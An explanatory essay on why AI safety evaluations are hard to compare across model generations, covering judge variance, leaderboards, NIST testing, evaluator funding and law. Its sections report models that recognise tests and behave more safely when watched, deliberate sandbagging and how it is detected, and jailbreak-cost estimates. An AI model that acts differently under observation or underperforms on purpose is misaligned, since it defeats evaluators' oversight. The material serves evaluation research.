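*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much a safety score depends on which model judges the answers. Messing, of New York University and MLCommons, had three judge models grade 141 answers to AILuminate prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers added 16.7%, for a total of about 61%.

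The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, but the judges' differing reactions to the wording accounted for another 12.4%. These reactions could explain why Zhang found that wording can shift results a great deal. Zhang used one judge, so the results would have included the full effect of that judge's reaction.

Testing more answers doesn't solve the problem. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

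J/M + A/N + D/(N × M),

where M is the number of judges and N the number of answers. J is the variance between judges, A the variance between answers, and D the variance from judges' disagreements about particular answers. A larger N reduces the second and third terms but leaves J/M as it was. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and works out what it means for the size of a benchmark.

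A standard error that ignores the judges is therefore too small, by 53% to 70% in Messing's analyses of safety and ideology ratings. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the true standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. The estimates come from only 36 prompts and three judges, but the combined share of all the judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was removed.

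High agreement between judges can also be due to chance. About 94% of the answers in Messing's sample were safe, and two judges who each flagged 6% of answers at random would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or 89%, of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns against relying on raw agreement for this reason. It found that judge models were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another.

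Much of this error cancels out if the same judge grades both generations, because any excess strictness lowers both scores. It doesn't cancel if something in the newer model's style affects the judge's grading. The full error returns when testers replace the judge, which they will eventually have to do because developers withdraw judge models too. Messing notes that AILuminate has already replaced its group of judges with a single evaluator trained by MLCommons. Testers can measure the effect of such a change by having the old and new judges grade the same stored answers.

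### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can change a model's answers, whereas changing the judge affects only how they are scored. Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that more capable models seem to be more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behaviour tests.

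The published figures don't show a steady rise, however. In 16% of samples from Apollo's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gave an honesty test to six open models and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. These figures come from different tests and scoring methods, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

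The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned fewer of those it recognised. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats spoken awareness as only a lower bound on actual awareness. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, Ivanov describes an experiment in which testers planted fake labels in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when the label indicated a test of dangerous hacking skills, but rarely mentioned the label's influence in its final answer.

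Experiments also provide evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker describes how researchers edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

A simple calculation shows what this can do to a long series. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, u its rate of misconduct when it doesn't, and v its rate when it does. The measured rate is then

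(1 − a)u + av.

Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and in 5% when it does. If it recognises the test in 10% of runs, its measured rate of unsafe behaviour is 18.5%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises the test in 60% of runs, the measured rate falls to 11%. This looks like a large improvement, even though the successor behaves no better when it thinks a situation is real.

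To correct for this, testers would need to know *a* for both models, but the models' statements give only a minimum value for it. Keeping the test unchanged doesn't help, and may make the problem worse if later models have learned about its scenarios in training. The think tank IAPS points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release and safeguard decisions to risk thresholds that depend partly on such tests.

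### Three scales instead of one safety score

Combining several benchmarks into one safety score creates another problem, because the benchmarks may measure different things. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of eight benchmarks and 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete results. A single factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%:

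- **Refusal strictness**, or how readily a model turns down requests.
- **Truthfulness**, which was almost unrelated to strictness.
- **Contextual harm**, which was moderately related to strictness.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful. Success on two tests of harmful requests had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with success on a test of harmless ones. If a developer's next model refuses more of everything, its average safety score may rise because the average includes more tests that reward refusal than tests that penalize it. A separate series for each of the three factors would make such a change easier to see.

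The study also shows how a short test can replace a long one. In item response theory, the information that a question provides is

a²P(1 − P),

where P is the chance that the model passes and a is now the question's discrimination. If a is 1, a question with an even chance provides 0.25 units of information, and one that the model passes 95% of the time provides less than 0.05. An *adaptive test* picks the most informative question for the current estimate of the model's ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and picks again.

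About ten questions chosen this way estimated a model's full score on each of three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. With 50 questions, though, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A short test also has any faults the full one has, and the best questions for today's models may not suit later ones.

### Detecting a silent change of model

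Short tests make it practical to check whether a provider has changed the model behind an unchanged name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first compared models by ability, and found that a 40-question test could separate 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs on at least one benchmark. The models in each of the other 41 pairs were too similar in ability to separate this way, but they still typically gave different results on more than 1,000 questions.

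A tester can use those differences as a fingerprint by storing a model's results on chosen questions and asking the same questions again later. The researchers tried this with 500 questions on each of 16 models available through an online service, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Because a model doesn't always repeat its own answers, the tester first has to measure how much they normally vary. This method could reveal a redirection like Google's, but only if the tester has kept results for individual questions.

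Patterns of answers can also reveal a model that changes its behaviour for a test. Researchers told models to be as cautious as possible, sometimes throughout a test and sometimes only on certain questions. Selective caution produced odd patterns, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. A check for such patterns caught 80% to 100% of these models when set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, but comparing their ability with earlier results caught 84% of them. The researchers didn't test models trained to evade these checks.

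All these comparisons assume that a model stays the same between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that test results would gradually become outdated if models kept learning from their users. Leading models were not doing this at scale when the article appeared in January 2026. If they start to, testers will need to repeat tests while a model is in use, and the model might learn from the tests too.

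### What OpenAI's system cards carry forward

Developers publish many of their safety results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 updated the baseline safety results for the GPT-5 series and described two additions to the tests, one on mental health and one on emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares the new model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

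A test can keep its title while its prompts or judge change. To count the tests that OpenAI repeated unchanged, readers would need a version number for each test, like those in Inspect Evals.

The older models' scores can change from card to card as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses scores from recent versions of those models, which may differ from the scores in earlier cards. Suppose one card gives model A 90% and its successor B 92%, and the next gives B 94% and C 95%. Subtracting A's score from C's gives a gain of 5 points, but adding the gains within each card, as in a chained price index, gives 2 + 1 = 3 points. The better estimate is 3 if the test became easier between the cards, or 5 if OpenAI made B safer after its release. Rerunning the original version of B on the newer test would show which happened.

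OpenAI also updates models without renaming them. Its *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so even a full model name may not identify which version OpenAI tested. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers give the exact version and test date with every score.

### Public trackers in 2026

Comparing a model with its predecessor also doesn't show whether a developer's safeguards are stronger or weaker than its competitors'. The research non-profit FAR.AI gave this as a reason for launching a public leaderboard in July 2026. Artificial Analysis launched a safety index in December, and the security company Gray Swan was already running private tests on new releases.

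FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to find one for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

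The leaderboard's dollar scale has no upper limit, like METR's scale in hours, but the cost of breaking a model depends on the attack tools as well as the model. Better tools would make an unchanged model cheaper to break. FAR.AI promises to add new models and keep raising its minimum standard, now at version 1.0, as attacks and defences develop. A model that meets version 1.0 could therefore fail a later version without becoming less safe.

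Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It uses four public tests and one of the firm's own. The firm calls the index a starting point and plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks. It will preserve the first baseline by keeping the launch results in the original article and putting new ones on a separate leaderboard. But every broader version will need an overlap run, in which the same models are scored on both the old and new versions. The firm has often revised its coding index, so the safety index may change often too.

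Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, dates its measurements and publishes a changelog. One benchmark, on hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, has already reached version 2.0. The tracker has results for 54 models on chemical weapons safeguards but only 20 on cheating at ordinary tasks. Gray Swan also runs public attack competitions. In the November competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but success rates depend on who enters and what they have learned from earlier rounds.

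The technology company F5 publishes a monthly leaderboard without linking the scores in one edition to those in the next. According to F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 lost between 11 and 18 points from one edition to the next in 2026, and one of them fell from 91.03 to 73.31. The weights of a released open model don't change, so the drops probably came from the tests or from how F5 ran the models. A reader who saw only the scores could easily conclude that the models had become less safe.

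## Who pays for AI evaluation and who is obliged to repeat it

The organisations behind these leaderboards can revise or close them whenever they like, because nobody requires them to keep their results comparable. The US government's standards agency, NIST, has been testing AI for much longer, having evaluated face recognition software in various forms since 2000. No law makes developers take part, but they keep submitting new software because many of their customers expect a NIST result.

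### NIST's face recognition tests

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, or searches a large collection for a match. NIST used to test this software every few years. In 2017 it began accepting software at any time, according to SecureIDNews' *NIST launches ongoing face recognition test to evaluate accuracy*. It later split the programme into one part for identifying people and another for analysing images, but kept the procedures for taking part the same.

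A developer adapts its software to NIST's published programming interface and tries the software on a small set of validation images. The developer then encrypts the software and sends NIST a download link, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of the tests. NIST reruns the validation images to check that its computers produce the same output as the developer's. It runs the software on the test images, which it withholds from developers, only after this check.

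*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the other protections. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it processes or contact a server. If NIST catches the software trying to make a connection, it stops all tests for the organisation that submitted it and deletes that organisation's reports. In most tests a developer may submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its product to the test. A developer could still raise its score without seeing the photographs, by trying many small changes and keeping those that helped, but with three attempts a year this would take a long time.

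The main protection is that developers send their face recognition software to NIST, so the test images stay there. When an outside evaluator tests a chatbot on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. Evaluators would find it hard to copy NIST's arrangement for the most capable AI models, because the weights are among their developers' most valuable secrets. The arrangement also relies on face recognition software being small enough to run on NIST's own computers.

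NIST updates its comparison report whenever it finishes testing a new algorithm, so old and new ones appear together. It runs each developer's two latest algorithms on every active test. Suppose a developer's latest algorithm is A, and it submits B just as NIST obtains a new set of passport photographs. NIST runs both algorithms on the new photographs, and it already has A's results on the old ones. In this way, NIST gets results for one algorithm from each developer on both sets without a special study.

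But Algorithm A drops out because NIST doesn't normally run older software on new images. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an old algorithm could outperform its successors and still be missing from the main results page. NIST archives the old reports, but a reader who looks only at the main page could miss a decline in performance.

The tests have still produced a useful long-term record. In 2018 NIST reported that the most accurate algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010.

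Developers can enter NIST's face recognition evaluations for free, so NIST and sometimes other agencies pay for them. The US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a related prize challenge in 2017, according to Identity Week's *NIST launches new face recognition evaluation*. Developers take part because many public and private contracts expect or require a NIST evaluation, as Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains. Those who do well advertise their results. For example, Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* lists an article in which the company ROC claims the top place among American developers. It also lists an article about NIST pausing its face and iris tests for a system upgrade.

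Customers give developers a reason to submit each new product for testing. This works well for accuracy tests of face recognition software, because buyers want accuracy above all. A company buying a chatbot may care more about its usefulness than about how often it helps people make weapons, since others would suffer most of that harm. Customer demand is therefore likely to support safety tests less reliably.

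### The evaluators' budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million per financial year and what it calls "long-term resourcing commitments". Its annual budget is about 175 times what the British environment ministry pays each year to keep the plankton survey going. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over three years, this would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

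The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards and gives grants to other researchers. It is part of the science department, so ministers can change its priorities without a new law. In 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. A large budget doesn't guarantee that the institute will repeat old tests.

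The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's current funding at $11 million and describes the administration's request to raise this to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million.

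In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to approve the money separately each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The bill also allows the commerce secretary to study whether to move CAISI or make it a separate agency (House Science Committee, 2026).

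Six years of authorised funding would be a longer commitment than most AI evaluators have, but CAISI would still be exposed to the annual budget disputes that have threatened the Mauna Loa record. The temporary measure that funds US science agencies expires on 11 December 2026. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that Congress had not yet agreed on the 2027 budget.

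METR depends on donations. Its first large grant came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR shared the $38 million award with the research institution RAND and received about $17 million of it. RAND's part of the work deals mainly with misuse of AI, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

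METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Developers charge for use of their models by the token, which is a piece of text, so this is support in kind. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for access or test that developer's models less.

METR also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its policy used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that fundraising limits METR's hiring, because it competes for staff with AI companies that pay so well.

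Epoch AI, which runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, relies mainly on philanthropy. Its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Unlike METR, Epoch AI has also done paid work for an AI developer, which led to a dispute over its mathematics test, FrontierMath.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems by professional mathematicians, in November 2024. It kept almost all the problems unpublished to prevent contamination. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

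That day Epoch AI added a note to its paper disclosing that OpenAI had supported the project. OpenAI had in fact commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had most of the solutions. Their contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership before o3's launch. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that a developer was paying for the work or would see it.

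Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied in January 2025 that the institute had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set whose solutions OpenAI would not have, to check OpenAI's results. The set was to contain 50 problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it could have gained from them without doing so. A developer that knows which kinds of problem a test contains can choose the version of its model that does best on those problems, or collect similar material for training. An agreement not to train on the test itself doesn't rule out either practice. Rival developers had no such access, so comparisons of their models with OpenAI's were open to doubt even if OpenAI kept its word.

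The score of 25% was also hard to reproduce. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and Epoch AI's version of the test had more problems, so nobody could attribute the gap to any one cause.

When Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 48 problems, it again withheld some of them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28, but not for the other 20. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If OpenAI had exploited its access, its model should have done better on the 28.

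This result is reassuring, but the withheld problems may simply be easier than the ones OpenAI has seen. Epoch AI can check this by comparing the gap for OpenAI's models with the gap for other developers' models. If other developers' models also score about 30 points higher on the withheld problems, those problems are easier, and OpenAI's access gave it no visible advantage. If they score 50 points higher, OpenAI's models are doing suspiciously well on the problems the company has seen.

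The withheld problems and Epoch AI's disclosure of who has access to which ones are improvements, but they don't change who owns the test. A developer that pays for a test can later decline to pay for a new edition, and an evaluator that hopes for another contract has some reason not to annoy the developer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoids that conflict by refusing payment, but it still needs a developer's permission to see internal information. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

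The first results came out on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a little over half a year's work for one person. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

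The estimate depends on a baseline that Anthropic supplied, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. For example, if the company's index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 afterwards, but the true earlier rise was 13.6, the ratio would fall to 1.4 without any change in the recent results. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

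Outsiders can check only part of this work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

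The redactions make the assessment difficult to repeat, though they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and Anthropic's reason for them is plausible. Another evaluator who wants to find out in 2028 whether progress has sped up again can use METR's table to see which evidence to ask for, but only Anthropic can grant access to it.

METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, which had judged that its models of July 2026 were below an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

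Critics doubt that this is enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because many of its staff would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

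The published disagreement is some evidence against the charge about independence, but not against the one about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors after a bad report, but an AI company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. A long series of results is especially vulnerable to this, because the developer has to renew its consent many times.

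### What the law requires

The main laws require developers to test their models but let them choose the test. They do not require a particular test, or that the same test be repeated on each new model generation.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it names no protocol. Standardised tests make results easier to compare, but the "state of the art" requirement favours replacing them, since a test that met it in 2025 may be obsolete by 2027.

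The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess risks from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. They choose the methods, such as question sets or experiments with human volunteers. They must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but may use a different test each time.

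The code encourages one kind of direct comparison. A developer may do less work on a new model if it can show that the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one already judged safe. Part of the proof is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, so the developer needs results from the same tests for both. The exemption applies only when capability has not risen much, so it is least likely to produce comparisons when a new model is a big advance.

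California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Developers may revise their framework if they publish the change and their reasons. The law does not specify a test or require developers to repeat one.

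New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. This would have made tests easier to repeat, but would not have required anyone to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which also has no provisions on naming or repeating tests.

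The federal government's own testing is harder to judge. According to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The government has not published the framework. Classification could protect the test questions well, much as NIST protects its photographs. But if the method is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies use the same test each year or test every leading model.

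Companies have also voluntarily pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not specify what these evaluators will measure. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader federal bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call.

American education law requires the government to continue NAEP's long-term trend test. No AI law discussed here protects a particular series of measurements in this way.

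### Who wants a new test and who wants the old one

Where no law requires a test to be repeated, the series continues only if someone with money or influence wants it to. As with SWE-bench Verified, a developer's preference depends on how well its own models score. If its newest model refuses fewer dangerous requests than the previous one, comparing the two harms the company most, and it can avoid the comparison by switching to a new test with no earlier results.

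The developer's rivals gain from exposing the decline only if they are willing to have their own models measured the same way, so each may prefer not to raise it. NIST's face recognition tests avoid this problem because a company that doesn't take part can lose contracts.

Evaluators have good scientific reasons to build new tests. METR, for example, needed longer tasks because the best models could do most of the old ones. New tests also appeal more to donors and researchers, since a warning about a new danger gets more attention than the tenth measurement of a familiar one. Academics can publish a paper about a new benchmark and collect citations when others use it. Rerunning a five-year-old benchmark takes similar care but rarely leads to a paper.

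Governments want early warning of danger, which gives them a reason to pay for a baseline, but they also have other interests. Gates and Szakal report that the 2027 request for CAISI describes its purpose partly as promoting "America’s technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Under the request, CAISI would also analyse Chinese models. A record showing that American models had become less safe would help the center's security work but not its promotional work, so its leaders would have to decide which mattered more.

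The British government has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The AI Security Institute gets early access to models by working closely with their developers, and a developer might become less cooperative after a series of unflattering results. The October package also includes a new laboratory for biological threats, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the extra money for the institute that tests those models. None of this shows that the institute has softened a result, but statisticians have protection from their governments partly so that nobody has to rely on good character alone.

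Insurers have perhaps the clearest interest in repeating an old test. To price cover for harm caused by AI, an insurer needs to know whether the risk has gone up since last year, and can raise premiums if so. But insurers can also exclude AI from a policy, which is much cheaper than paying for a series of tests. They would benefit more from the tests if courts or laws made developers pay for a larger share of the harm.

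An honest comparison of a developer's current and earlier models helps investors decide whether to buy its shares, but those who already own shares may lose money when the comparison is published. Long-term owners who hold shares in many companies have more reason to want a record of such comparisons, because an accident at one developer could damage all of those companies.

The public and future researchers have the most to gain from a long record of safety measurements, but they have little influence over which tests a developer chooses. A similar problem is one reason governments pay for unemployment surveys instead of waiting for employers to do so.

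### The case against fixed official tests

A law requiring every developer to run the same official test on each new model would make that test an obvious target for training. Kentucky's schools produced large gains on the state's own test that barely appeared on the national test, NAEP, and an AI developer has far more control over its model's training than a school has over its pupils. The temptation to train for the test grows as the result has more effect on whether a company can release its model.

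Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made their models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. If legislators required one of these tests now, developers would have to keep running it even if researchers later found that it measured the wrong thing.

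Threats also change. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Constantin reports that by late 2025 Slater's team considered the tests "useless". If a law had named one of those benchmarks as the official measure, later models would all have scored near the maximum, and the flat scores could have looked like stability while the models' real hacking ability continued to grow.

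Evaluators sometimes can't repeat a study even when they want to. METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers, which required the programmers to do some of their tasks without AI. In a follow-up, some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore describes the method as unreliable and suggests that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed. If METR had been legally required to repeat the trial every year, the results would have become steadily less informative.

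These objections are strong against a single public test that never changes and decides whether a company may release a model, but weaker against a duty to repeat measurements. NIST changes its photographs but still runs successive algorithms on the same sets, and it withholds the photographs from the companies it tests. A law could likewise require a developer that replaces a safety test to run the old and new versions once on the same models. The law wouldn't have to name either test, so legislators wouldn't have to predict which threats will matter in 2030.

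Such a duty would still have costs. The developer would have to keep its previous model running, and if the test belonged to an outside evaluator, somebody would have to pay for twice as much testing during the change. A developer could also weaken the comparison by choosing a bad test. Regulators would need staff who could recognise a bad test, and those staff could earn much more at the companies they would be checking.
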